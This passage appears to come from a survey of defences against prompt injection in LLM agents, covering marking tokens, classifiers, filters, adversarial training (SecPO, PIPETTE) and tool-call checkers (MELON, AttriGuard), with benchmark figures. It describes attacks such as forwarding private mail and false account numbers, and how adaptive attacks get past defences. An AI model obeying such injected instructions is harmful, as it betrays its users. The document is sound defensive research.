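On the same four models, *LTBD* reports attack success rates of 1.6% to 2.0% on SEP, compared with 2.8% to 6.7% for DefensiveTokens. Models with LTBD matched or beat the undefended ones in six of eight comparisons of answer quality. The largest loss was on Llama 3.1, whose win rate on SEP fell from 59% to 55%.

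The paper attributes LTBD's low attack success rate to the placement of its tokens. When all four were at the front of Llama 3.1's input, 34% of the SEP attacks succeeded, against 3% when they were at the boundaries. But DefensiveTokens are also at the front, and in the same paper only 2.8% of attacks succeeded against them on that model, so the version of LTBD with all four tokens at the front was probably just badly trained. LTBD's advantage over DefensiveTokens on SEP is roughly one to five percentage points, and the extra term in the loss may account for some of it.

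The LTBD paper calls the defence's overhead negligible but reports no timings. The claim is easy to believe, since four extra tokens can hardly slow an agent that reads thousands. All four benchmarks score written answers, so the paper doesn't test the defence with tool calls, which is a more serious gap.

Learned markers also lack some of the practical advantages of text-level defences, because only someone with access to a model's embeddings can train them. A company that rents a closed model would have to wait for the provider to supply them.

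### Screening with a small classifier

Screening is meant to stop the attacker's text from reaching the model, whereas marking leaves that text in place and relies on the model to ignore it.

PIGuard is a small classifier that labels a text as harmless or as an injection. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced it under the name InjecGuard, and *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) renamed it. Li and Liu trained the original version on about 61,000 harmless texts and 16,000 injections. They wanted to fix a common fault in earlier classifiers, which had learned to associate words such as "ignore" with attacks and flagged harmless sentences that contained them.

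To correct the bias, Li and Liu fed the classifier each token in its vocabulary separately. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They then had an LLM write 1,000 harmless sentences using the flagged tokens, added these to the training data, and retrained the classifier from scratch. Accuracy on harmless sentences with trigger words rose from 64% to 87%, and the classifier still caught about as many injections as before.

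| Detector | Injections caught | Ordinary harmless texts passed | Harmless texts with trigger words passed | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecGuard | 77% | 86% | 87% | 15 ms |
| PromptGuard (Meta, 2024) | 97% | 27% | 1% | 15 ms |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a detector | 79% | 91% | 87% | 7,907 ms |

InjecGuard came close to GPT-4o in accuracy and was about 500 times faster. Its results are impressive for such a small model, but it still missed nearly a quarter of the injections. PromptGuard caught more injections than either, but only because it flagged almost everything. A classifier only labels text, and if the agent discards every flagged email, each false alarm can leave a task undone.

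### Removing the suspect passage

PromptArmor needs no training. Before the agent reads a tool result, a second, off-the-shelf LLM checks whether the text contains an injection. If it finds one, it quotes the injected passage. Ordinary software then searches the text for the quoted words in order, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes the match. The agent continues with the remaining text.

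Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, again with a GPT-4.1 agent. When GPT-4.1 also served as the filter, it wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean tool results and missed 0.13% of contaminated ones. None of the attacks succeeded, and utility under attack rose from 64% to 72%. The filter worked even though GPT-4.1 is easy to hijack, which suggests that a model can recognise an injection when asked to look for one, even if it would follow the same injection while doing another task.

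Performance depends heavily on the size of the filter model. With GPT-3.5, the false-alarm rate was 11%, and utility under attack fell below that of the undefended agent. The smallest model they tried, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 63% of clean tool results. Shi and colleagues describe the method as computationally efficient, but they mainly mean that it needs no training. They give no running times, and an extra call to a large model for each tool result could take from a fraction of a second to the eight seconds that Li and Liu measured for GPT-4o.

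DataFilter, the method of Wang, Chen and colleagues, uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained for this one job. The filter receives the user's request and the outside text, and writes the text out again without the injection. It doesn't output an explicit verdict. The training set was built from 19,000 ordinary examples. Each appeared once in clean form, to be copied unchanged, and three more times, each with a different style of injection at the start, middle or end.

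This simple method caused some odd failures. Early versions of the filter deleted an injection and then invented a continuation for the text, so Wang, Chen and colleagues added examples of text that breaks off abruptly and must be left unfinished. The filter could also damage the structured format of data returned by tools. The software therefore separates the fields, filters each one and reassembles them.

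The filter needed to see the user's request. A version without it blocked every attack on AgentDojo, but only by deleting anything that resembled an instruction, including harmless ones.

Wang, Chen and colleagues compared several text-level defences on AgentDojo with the same GPT-4o agent. The table gives each defence's highest attack success rate and lowest utility under attack across four static attacks.

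| Defence | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 81.4% | 45.8% |
| Delimiters | 32.1% | 77.3% | 55.1% |
| Sandwiching | 21.8% | 82.5% | 68.3% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 35.7% | 71.1% | 29.5% |
| PromptArmor | 2.5% | 72.2% | 67.1% |
| DataFilter | 1.2% | 79.4% | 72.4% |

DataFilter reduced benign utility by two percentage points and stopped nearly all of the attacks, though an adaptive attack later got past it in 83% of cases. The DataFilter paper estimates from published server speeds that the filter added about half a second to a task, which is 17.5% of the running time with GPT-4o and 4% with the slower GPT-5.1. Because the filter has to write out everything it keeps, a long report would take it much longer than the short records in AgentDojo.

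PromptArmor lost nine points of benign utility in this comparison. Shi and colleagues could not have noticed this loss because they reported utility only under attack. The result may be unfair to PromptArmor. Its code was not public, so Wang, Chen and colleagues rebuilt it and wrote part of the prompt themselves, and they were comparing it with their own method.

Even with these reservations, DataFilter is the strongest example of text-level defence when security, utility and delay are considered together. Its explainability is weaker, because a developer can compare the email before and after filtering to see what the filter removed, but not why. Its security also held up on other benchmarks, where Wang, Chen and colleagues found that at most about 2% of attacks succeeded on InjecAgent and 5% on SEP. Wang and colleagues did not include DataFilter in MetaPI, but they did test PromptArmor,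 sandwiching and spotlighting there, and none of the defences they tested consistently combined strong utility with strong security.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Benchmarks contain far more injections than an ordinary inbox. This makes filters look better than they would in use, because the share of alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are. If a fraction π of documents contain an injection, and a filter flags a fraction d of those and a fraction f of the clean ones, then

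share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose an agent reads 100,000 documents, 100 of which contain an injection. PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 would catch practically all of the 100, but it would also flag 0.56% of the 99,900 clean documents, or 559 of them, so about 85% of its alarms would be false. If half of the documents contained injections, more than 99% of its alarms would be correct.

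| Filter | False-alarm rate | Injections caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 99,900) | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 0.07% | 100 | 70 | 59% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 100 | 559 | 15% |
| InjecGuard | 14.26% | 77 | 14,246 | 0.5% |

The rates for PromptArmor and InjecGuard come from different test sets, so the table doesn't compare them fairly. But it does show that for most alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to be below roughly the share of documents that contain attacks, which is 0.1% here. An operator can reduce false alarms by making a classifier less sensitive, but it will then miss more injections.

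The chance of a false alarm also grows as an agent reads more documents during a task. If it reads ten clean documents and the errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.56% per document gives a 5.5% chance of at least one false alarm, while a rate of 14.26% gives a 79% chance.

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person reviews each one, PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 would produce about 660 cases to read for every 100 attacks, and the reviewer might soon stop paying attention. If the software blocks the whole document, hundreds of harmless emails never reach the agent. Deleting only the suspect passage does much less harm, since the agent can often do without one sentence. This is a good reason to prefer PromptArmor or DataFilter to a classifier that rejects whole documents, provided the deleted text doesn't contain something the agent needs, such as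 the amount due.

### The two bills

A filter is well suited to stopping the forwarding attack. When the assistant requests the latest email, the software passes it through the filter before adding it to the context. If PIGuard flags the email and the software discards it, the private mail is safe but the bill remains unpaid. PromptArmor should find and delete the order to forward the mail. DataFilter should copy out the email without that order but keep "please pay by Friday", because the user asked for the bill to be paid. With either PromptArmor or DataFilter, the assistant then reads an ordinary bill and pays it. Shi and colleagues illustrate PromptArmor with a very similar case, in which an agent must make a payment and the attacker has hidden an instruction in the transaction history.

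In the false-account attack, the email contains an amount, a due date and an account number, like any other bill. PIGuard learned to recognise injections from examples, and this email does not resemble them. PromptArmor can look for a conflict between the text and the user's request, but there is none, since the user and the attacker both want the bill paid. DataFilter keeps whatever is relevant to the request, which includes the account number, so it would copy the attacker's number unchanged.

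Marking doesn't help either, even if it works perfectly. The model would treat everything in the email as data and ignore any instructions in it. But the account number is data, and the user has told the assistant to use it.

A larger filter or more training examples would not solve this, because nothing in the email or the user's request shows whose account it is, apart from crude signs such as an unexpected country code. The filter therefore has the same dilemma as the agent in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument.

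## The case for training the model or reading its internal signals

A developer has to train a model to resist injections only once, and every agent built on the model then benefits. The agents need not run any slower, because the trained model is the same size as before and no second model has to check the email. They can also still read the whole email, because nothing has to delete part of it. The training can require only modest computing resources. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 27 billion parameters in seven hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

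Wang and colleagues object that nobody can guarantee how a trained model will behave, but they tested none of the seven model-level defences they collected. Four of those defences change the model's weights, and three monitor its internal signals for signs of an attack.

### From StruQ to Meta-SecAlign

In StruQ, a method from 2025, the developer first puts the user's request in one type of message and outside text, such as an email, in another. The software that assembles the input prevents text in the email from ending its own message and starting a new one. An attacker can still type an imitation of the boundary between messages, so the model has to learn to treat only the real one as a boundary.

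It learns this from examples. StruQ's developers plant an injection in the outside text and fine-tune the model to answer as if the injection were not there. Let x′ be the input with the injection, y⁺ the right answer, and π(y | x) the probability that the model gives answer y to input x. Training minimises

−log π(y⁺ | x′)

DefensiveTokens have the same objective, but their developers train only five embeddings, whereas StruQ changes the model itself.

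SecAlign also shows the model what to avoid. Its successor, Meta-SecAlign, builds the training examples without human annotators:

1. Take an ordinary example, such as a request to summarise a letter.
2. Paste the instruction from an unrelated example at the start or end of the letter.
3. Let the undefended model summarise the clean letter. This summary is the right answer, y⁺.
4. Let the undefended model carry out the pasted instruction by itself. This is the hijacked answer, y⁻.

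The developers then apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way of teaching a model to prefer one answer to another. It minimises

L = −log σ(β [log (π(y⁺ | x′) / π₀(y⁺ | x′)) − log (π(y⁻ | x′) / π₀(y⁻ | x′))])

where π₀ is the undefended model, σ again maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant, often 0.1. The loss falls when the model makes the right answer more likely, or the hijacked answer less likely, than the undefended model did. The comparison with π₀ is there to stop the model from drifting so far from the original that it loses its abilities.

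Meta-SecAlign worked very well against fixed attacks, reducing the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B on the SEP benchmark from 98.1% to 1.8%. However, adaptive attacks later succeeded against it more than 95% of the time. Its effect on utility seems to depend on the model. He and colleagues found that a Llama 3.1 8B agent's benign utility on AgentDojo was 30% with Meta-SecAlign and 40% without it. Chen and colleagues measured a loss of only two points with the larger Qwen3.6-27B.

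### The instruction hierarchy

StruQ and SecAlign distinguish two sources of text, while the instruction hierarchy, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2024, ranks several. The developer's system prompt comes first, then the user's request, then whatever the tools return, and in a conflict the model should follow the higher-ranked message. In the bill errand, the assistant can in principle act on a due date in the email, which fits the user's request, and still refuse an order to forward private mail.

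OpenAI trained its open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to follow an instruction hierarchy. When He and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, static attacks succeeded 47% of the time on average, and an adaptive attack with up to 248 attempts per case succeeded in 37 of 40 cases. We can't tell how much the training helped, because there is no version of GPT-OSS-20B without it to compare, but it evidently didn't make the model safe to use as an agent.

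### SecPO: a different reference and stronger practice attacks

Sizhe Chen, who also led the work on StruQ and SecAlign, and his colleagues argue in the SecPO paper that Meta-SecAlign has two faults. Its loss ties the model to the undefended model's behaviour on injected inputs, which is the behaviour that training should remove. Meta-SecAlign also trains only on weak, fixed attacks.

To correct the first fault, Chen and colleagues imagine an ideal model that always acts as if the injection were absent and is otherwise identical to the undefended model. No such model exists, but its answers to the training examples are easy to obtain by giving the undefended model the clean input, x. The new loss is

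L = −log σ(β [log (π(y⁺ | x′) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (π(y⁻ | x′) / π₀(y⁻ | x))])

The only change is that π₀ now receives x instead of x′. Let r be the logarithm of the ratio of the right answer's probability to the hijacked answer's. In a made-up example, suppose that r is −5 for the undefended model with the injection and 20 without it, and that training has raised r to 20 even with the injection. Under the old loss, the term in square brackets is 20 − (−5) = 25, so the example has little effect on further training. Under the new loss, the term is 20 − 20 = 0, and at β = 0.1 the example's gradient is about 6.6 times as large as under the old loss. The increase is mostly in examples where the injection strongly affected the undefended model.

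Chen and colleagues correct the second fault with adversarial training, in which they attack the model as it learns and train it on the attacks that work best. For each example, in each of 30 rounds, one LLM proposes eight injections, the current version of the model responds, and another LLM scores how close each injection came to succeeding. The best of the 240 injections goes into the training set. This took 18 hours on 16 GPUs for Llama 3.1 8B. They reused the 19,157 resulting examples to train Qwen3.6-27B, which is why the larger model took less time.

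They then tested the Llama model on 1,024 SEP examples with two attacks that were not used in its training, genetic search and TAP. Genetic search creates new injections from the most promising earlier ones, while TAP explores a tree of variations and drops the weak branches. Each attack had up to 800 attempts per example, and an example counted as broken if any attempt succeeded.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
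|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search, 800 attempts | 100.0% | 89.1% | 12.3% |
| TAP, 800 attempts | 100.0% | 84.6% | 12.2% |
| Attacker model trained against the target, 10 attempts | 98.7% | 95.1% | 7.0% |
| Average utility on six benchmarks | 46.9% | 47.3% | 47.5% |

Adversarial training with the old loss reduced the success rate of genetic search from 89.1% to 29.2%, and the new loss reduced it to 12.3%. On Qwen3.6-27B, where the practice attacks had been designed for a different model, adversarial training alone reduced the rate only from 93.7% to 60.9%, and adding the new loss reduced it to 13.3%.

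SEP tests whether a model follows stray instructions when it writes an answer. It doesn't test whether an agent makes harmful tool calls, so Chen and colleagues also ran Qwen3.6-27B as an agent, although they had not trained it on agent tasks. They used AgentDojo, AgentDyn and DTaP-Bench, a collection of longer tasks from 12 areas of work.

| Qwen3.6-27B as an agent | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
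|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: benign utility | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| AgentDojo: static attack success | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo: genetic search, 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| AgentDyn: benign utility | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |
| AgentDyn: static attack success | 22.0% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| DTaP-Bench: utility under attack | 65.8% | 70.0% | 74.5% |
| DTaP-Bench: static attack success | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

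The AgentDyn result is evidence against the worry that a model trained to ignore instructions in outside text will also ignore information it needs. In one task, the user asks the agent to check the rating of newly bought shoes and replace them if it is below 4.0. The SecPO agent found a rating of 3.2 and bought a better pair within the budget. It completed 43 of the 60 AgentDyn tasks, as many as the undefended agent.

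The 8.8% success rate for adaptive attacks on AgentDojo comes from seven successful attacks in 80 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 17%. None of the 80 cases came from the banking environment, where a hijacked agent could move money. All the AgentDojo runs also repeated the user's request, as sandwiching does, so the figures reflect the combined effect of training and prompting. The median cost of a successful attack was $13.20, compared with $2.56 against Meta-SecAlign, but the higher cost won't deter anyone who hopes to redirect a large payment.

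Most of the remaining successful attacks presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's own. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP-Bench, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong. Injections that tried to change something central to the user's task, such as a medical diagnosis, succeeded in 12.3% of cases. Even these injections contained an instruction, so SecPO probably shares marking's weakness to the false-account attack.

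SecPO also assumes that someone has labelled every piece of text as trusted or untrusted. Its developers say that following only those outside instructions that fit the user's request is an open problem. They do not report how running times compare with and without the defence. A large delay would be surprising, since the trained model has the same architecture and adds no checking step, but the model could take more or fewer steps to finish a task.

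### RETA: reasoning about the user's task

SecPO's developers disabled written reasoning in their main experiments. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, put reasoning at the centre of their defence, which they call RETA. They argue that most defences ask whether a text looks like an injection, and an attacker can keep rewriting the text until it doesn't. The attacker cannot rewrite the user's request. RETA therefore trains the model to make two checks after each tool result:

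- Does the latest result contain anything that tries to redirect the agent?
- Does the next tool call follow from the user's request, and not from instructions in the results?

In the forwarding attack, the model should detect the instruction to forward the mail and find that the user's request, "pay the bill in the latest email", doesn't call for it. The payment passes the second check, but so does a payment to a false account, because the user asked the assistant to pay and the check doesn't establish who owns the account.

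A pilot experiment with Qwen3-4B suggests that including written reasoning in the training examples helps. The researchers fine-tuned the model on successful attacks, once with the reasoning and once without.

| Qwen3-4B on AgentDojo | Undefended | Trained without reasoning | Trained with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign utility | 61.9% | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Success of unfamiliar static attacks | 33.3% | 19.6% | 4.2% |
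| Success of genetic search | 57.5% | 40.0% | 27.5% |

Reasoning improved all three figures, but the agent was still fairly easy to hijack and had lost seven points of utility. The full method adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts whole tasks and is rewarded for finishing the user's task, rejecting the attacker's, and making both checks. Against six adaptive attacks on AgentDojo, RETA kept the success rate of each below 10%, with averages of 2.9% and 3.8% on its two target models. It preserved most of the agents' utility. The model also has to write out its checks before each action, so it loses part of the speed advantage of training.

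### PIPETTE: varied attacks and word-by-word feedback

PIPETTE comes from the same four researchers and keeps RETA's two checks. It discusses at greater length the problems of choosing practice attacks and losing utility.

Training a model against a more successful attacker does not necessarily make it more resistant to new attacks. He et al. compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the same 560 training tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. But after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the strongest of three new attacks still succeeded against the model in 47.5% of cases, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. Training on PISmith's attacks gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons. The likely reason is that both attackers find a trick that works and then repeat it in different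 words.

PIPETTE rewards its attacker model for finding new tricks. An LLM describes how each successful injection redirected the agent, and a statistical method called dictionary learning reduces these descriptions to 32 basic strategies. Each new attack then earns

coverage reward = S × (1 − E)

where S is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 otherwise, and E runs from 0 to 1 according to how fully the known strategies explain the attack. A reworded version of an old trick has an E close to 1 and earns almost nothing. The software rebuilds the list of strategies every 25 training steps, so a new trick soon stops paying.

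The defending model then trains on the collected attacks. Its main reward is

defence reward = U × (1 − A)

where U is 1 if it completed the user's task and A is 1 if it completed the attacker's. An agent that stops as soon as it sees an injection earns nothing, just like one that obeys. The drawback of this reward is that it gives a single verdict on a long run and doesn't reveal which step was wrong.

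He and colleagues therefore add feedback on each token. During training they know where the injection is, so they can compute how likely the model would be to write a given token if someone told it to ignore the injection, and how likely if someone told it to obey. The token's score is

log (p(token | told to ignore) / p(token | told to obey))

In the forwarding attack, the payment tool's name should score well and the mail-sending tool's name badly. The hints are present only during training. In a test on Qwen3-4B, adding this score raised benign utility from 60.8% to 65.0%, slightly above the undefended model's 61.9%. With 97 tasks, that is a gain of four tasks from adding the score and three over the undefended model. The results are therefore better evidence that PIPETTE avoids a serious loss of utility than that it improves the model.

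He and colleagues then attacked three other models with TAP (up to 250 attempts) and genetic search (up to 248). They used 40 AgentDojo cases, ten from each world, in which static attacks had already hijacked an undefended Qwen3-4B. SecOPD, which appears in the table for comparison, trains a model to imitate how it would act if the injection were absent.

| Model and defence | TAP | Genetic search | Utility under genetic search | Benign utility |
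|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 7.5% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% | 30.0% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 40.0% | 70.0% | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, instruction hierarchy only | 50.0% | 92.5% | 85.0% | 50.5% |
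| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 82.5% | 49.5% |

The results on Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-OSS-20B are impressive. The result on Llama is less informative, because the attacks rarely worked on the undefended model either. With only forty cases, even the 0% is compatible with a true attack success rate of almost 9%. The LLM that wrote the attacks had only 4 billion parameters, while the SecPO evaluation used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model, for its genetic search on AgentDojo. PIPETTE's 5.0% on Qwen3.6-27B therefore doesn't show that it is more secure than SecPO, which had 8.8% on the same model.

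Unlike the SecPO researchers, He and colleagues measured running time. They timed Qwen3-4B on clean AgentDojo tasks.

| World | Seconds without PIPETTE | Seconds with PIPETTE | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 3.50 | 3.90 | +13% |
| Banking | 4.00 | 3.53 | −28% |
| Workspace | 4.40 | 4.63 | +16% |
| Travel | 7.70 | 8.32 | +8% |

The agent took about 5% longer on average across all 97 tasks. In the same test, MELON took two to three and a half times as long as the undefended agent.

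### Reading attention and hidden states

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and monitor the model's internal signals as it reads. Wang and colleagues list three detectors of this kind. They say that two, Attention Tracker and PIShield, analyse attention, and that the third looks for anomalies in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

A simple attention detector would add up the share of attention that falls on the trusted instructions as the model begins its answer. If the share is usually around 60% but drops to 20% after the model reads a certain email, the email may have taken control. A detector based on hidden states can be a small classifier. It takes the list of numbers h from one layer and computes

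probability of an injection = σ(w·h + b)

where w and b are values learned from clean and injected examples. The model produces attention weights and hidden states anyway, so either kind of detector should add little delay, although Wang and colleagues timed neither.

The main appeal of reading a model's internal signals is that they can help explain why an input was flagged. A text classifier gives only a score, but an attention detector can point to the passage that drew the model's attention away from its instructions. Attention shows which text the model attended to, but a developer still has to infer whether the model followed instructions in it. An assistant that has to find an account number in an email, for example, must attend closely to the email even when it is harmless. Wang and colleagues therefore claim too much when they call such a shift physical evidence that the attacker's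 text gained authority it should not have. Hidden states are even harder for a person to interpret.

Wang and colleagues also point out that these detectors usually refuse to continue when they find something suspicious, which keeps the agent safe but leaves the bill unpaid. They propose using the attention signal to restrict only the suspect passage, but leave this to future research. The false-account attack might not trigger an alarm, because the model reads the account number for the reason the user intended.

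Like training, these detectors are out of reach for a company that rents a closed model, unless the provider runs them.

### How far the new results weaken the three-way claim

SecPO and PIPETTE are strong evidence that a trained model can resist adaptive attacks without becoming less useful. On Qwen3.6-27B, SecPO reduced the success rate of genetic search from 81% to 9%, and PIPETTE reduced it from 70% to 5%. Benign utility changed by about one point in each case. Wang and colleagues had no comparable results when they wrote their survey.

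PIPETTE comes closest to achieving all three goals. With Qwen3-4B, average static attack success on AgentDojo fell from 33.3% to 0.5%, benign utility did not fall, and runs took about 5% longer. The agent also writes down why it considers an action legitimate, so a person can inspect its stated reasons, whereas SecPO offers no explanation. If Wang and colleagues had obtained these results in their own experiment, they would have struggled to name a goal that PIPETTE missed, unless they rejected the stated reasons as an explanation. Rejecting them would be reasonable, because a model can write a plausible justification that played no part in its decision.

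But He and colleagues measured PIPETTE's speed on Qwen3-4B and ran the adaptive attacks on the complete defence with three other models, so no single model has published figures for its security under adaptive attack, its utility and its speed. Measuring all three on one model would be easy, and there is no obvious reason to expect a bad result.

The simulated tasks are a more serious limitation. Both teams relied mainly on benchmarks in which the attacker gives the agent an instruction, so their results are little evidence of how well the defences handle false data. Each team also tested its own defence. An outside group tested Meta-SecAlign in the MetaPI study, with disappointing results, but no outside group has yet tested SecPO or PIPETTE.

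Open weights help a company that runs its own model, since it can download SecPO or repeat the training. They also help attackers, who can practise on their own copy of the model indefinitely without anyone noticing, and can use more direct methods than trial and error. Two such attacks that Chen and colleagues tried on the Llama version of SecPO succeeded in 5.8% and 10.6% of cases. These rates are reassuring, but they don't rule out better attacks.

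The objection about guarantees still stands, because the theorem Chen and colleagues prove describes what their loss optimises under ideal conditions and does not establish how often an attack will succeed. Whether a small, uncertain failure rate is acceptable depends on what the agent can do. An assistant that only drafts replies could probably tolerate SecPO's seven failures in 80 under heavy attack, but one that pays bills without asking could not.

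## The case for checking each tool call with another model

An attacker can word an injection in many ways, but it can do harm through a tool only if the agent calls that tool. A checker between steps 4 and 5 of the agent loop receives each proposed call before it runs, so it can stop a harmful call even if nothing in the email looked like an attack. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an injection that got past PromptArmor because it was written as a routine company procedure, with none of the phrases typical of an attack. It could lead an agent to send a team's messages to an outside website, an action clearly unrelated to the user's request.

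A model can also judge cases that no written rule covers. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to prepare one dish on a menu. A note in the menu's footer tells the assistant to provide recipes and costs for every dish. A rule against harmful actions is unlikely to cover this, but a checker that compares actions with the user's request could flag the extra work.

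Like filters, these checkers work with closed models, but they don't have to interrupt a run if the agent ignores the injection.

### Task Shield: does the action serve the user's goals?

Task Shield compares everything that happens in a run with a list of the user's goals:

1. An LLM extracts every task from the user's request and adds it to the list.
2. The LLM also extracts the instructions in each later message, whether the message comes from the agent or from a tool.
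3. For each of these instructions, and for each tool call the agent proposes, the LLM gives a score from 0 to 1 for how much it contributes to each goal. Checking which rooms are free, for example, scores high if the user wants to book one.
4. Software adds up the scores. If the total is 0, the instruction or call counts as misaligned.
5. The software blocks misaligned tool calls, reminds the agent of the user's goals and lets it try again. Misaligned instructions in a tool result stay in the text, but the agent receives a warning with them.

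The threshold in step 4 is lenient. A call that the checker considers doubtful, and scores at 0.2, still goes through.

### MELON: would the agent do this without the user's request?

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, look for the cause of a tool call. If an attacker has taken control of the agent, its next call depends mainly on the injected text, so the agent should make much the same call even without the user's request. MELON tests this at every step:

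1. The agent proposes a tool call as usual.
2. The same model runs again on everything the tools have returned so far. A neutral request replaces the user's, asking the model to summarise the material and follow any instructions in it.
3. Software stores the tool calls from this masked run. It keeps them for later steps because the agent may finish the user's task before it starts on the attacker's.
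4. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, measures how similar the agent's new call is to each stored one. For emails it compares only the recipients, and for payments the recipient and the amount.
5. If any similarity exceeds 0.8, the software stops the run.

When the tool results contain no instructions, the masked run should make no tool calls, so the agent's call has nothing to match.

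### AttriGuard and VIGIL

AttriGuard reverses MELON's test by keeping the user's request and weakening the outside text. A helper model rewrites each tool result to keep the facts but remove the commands. For instance, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. The agent's model then runs again with the same request and past actions, but with the rewritten results. If it proposes the same call, AttriGuard allows the original call. If it doesn't use that tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call, and the agent continues with a warning. If it uses the same tool with different parameters, another LLM decides whether to allow the original call.

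He, Zhu and colleagues define the quantity they would ideally measure as

control effect of call c = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

where p(c) is the probability that the agent proposes c after reading the original text, and p₀(c) is the probability once the text can inform the agent but no longer steer it. If the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.88, the control effect is about 0.02, and the user's request probably explains the call. A drop from 0.9 to 0.01 gives 4.5, which points to the outside text. Providers of closed models rarely reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard only tests whether the call reappears.

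VIGIL (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Task Shield. Before the agent reads any outside text, an LLM turns the user's request into an outline of the task and a set of fixed constraints, such as "pay only merchants" for a travel booking. The agent then proposes several courses of action without executing them. A verifier rejects any that break the constraints, and then any that aren't necessary for the request. If none passes, the agent backtracks and tries another route. VIGIL also rewrites the descriptions that tell the agent what each tool does, because a malicious tool supplier could plant commands in them.

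All four methods need extra model calls, though at different points:

| Method | Extra model calls |
|---|---|
| Task Shield | One to extract instructions from each message, one to score each instruction or tool call, and more if the agent has to revise |
| MELON | One masked run at each step, plus calls to the embedding model |
| AttriGuard | Rewriting each new tool result, one repeat run at each step that proposes a tool call, and sometimes a final judge |
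| VIGIL | Writing the constraints once, then cleaning tool text, proposing alternatives and verifying them |

### Security, utility and cost

The table gives the results reported by each method's developers, with the undefended agent's figure first. Each method's figures can be compared with the undefended agent's in the same row, but not with those in other rows, because the attacks differ. Task Shield's figures are for the strongest of three static attacks, while MELON's and AttriGuard's are averages over four. VIGIL's are for the AgentDojo injections in SIREN, a benchmark made by VIGIL's developers.

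| Method and model | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield, GPT-4o | 47.7% → 2.1% | 69.1% → 73.2% | 50.1% → 69.8% |
| Task Shield, GPT-4o-mini | 27.2% → 2.2% | 68.0% → 68.0% | 49.9% → 54.5% |
| MELON, GPT-4o | 16.1% → 0.2% | 80.4% → 68.0% | 69.1% → 58.8% |
| MELON, Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% → 1.3% | 74.9% → 63.9% | 54.7% → 46.3% |
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 0.0% | 57.6% → 67.4% | 42.7% → 52.3% |
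| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% → 0.0% | 59.8% → 54.4% | 47.7% → 48.0% |
| VIGIL, Qwen3-max | 38.9% → 0.3% | 79.6% → 74.5% | 39.5% → 40.6% |
| VIGIL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.7% → 0.2% | 65.3% → 40.8% | 30.6% → 39.3% |

These are excellent security results against static attacks. Task Shield also has the best utility figures, but Jia and colleagues ran each task only once, and its gain in benign utility on GPT-4o was four tasks out of 97. Nine of the 13 attacks that still succeeded on GPT-4o were in the banking environment, perhaps because an attacker's payment there can resemble one the user wants.

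MELON loses utility under attack because it stops the whole run when it detects an attack. Against the strongest of the four attacks, GPT-4o completed 33% of user tasks with MELON and 54% without it. MELON also does not check the agent's written answers. In 48 of the 66 missed attacks that Zhu and colleagues examined, the attacker achieved the goal through the agent's reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive.

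AttriGuard raised benign utility on Gemini by ten points. Blocking tool calls can't make an agent more capable, so the gain may come from an instruction that AttriGuard adds to the prompt, which tells the agent to make independent calls together. On Llama, AttriGuard sometimes blocked legitimate calls because the model's two runs differed by chance, and benign utility on the long travel tasks fell by about 20%.

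VIGIL reduced the number of tasks an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro could complete by more than a third, which Lin and colleagues describe as a moderate loss. The case for VIGIL is stronger when the tools themselves are malicious. With Qwen3-max, it cut the success rate of 959 attacks through tool descriptions, results and error messages from 74% to 8%, although the agent completed only 28% of user tasks.

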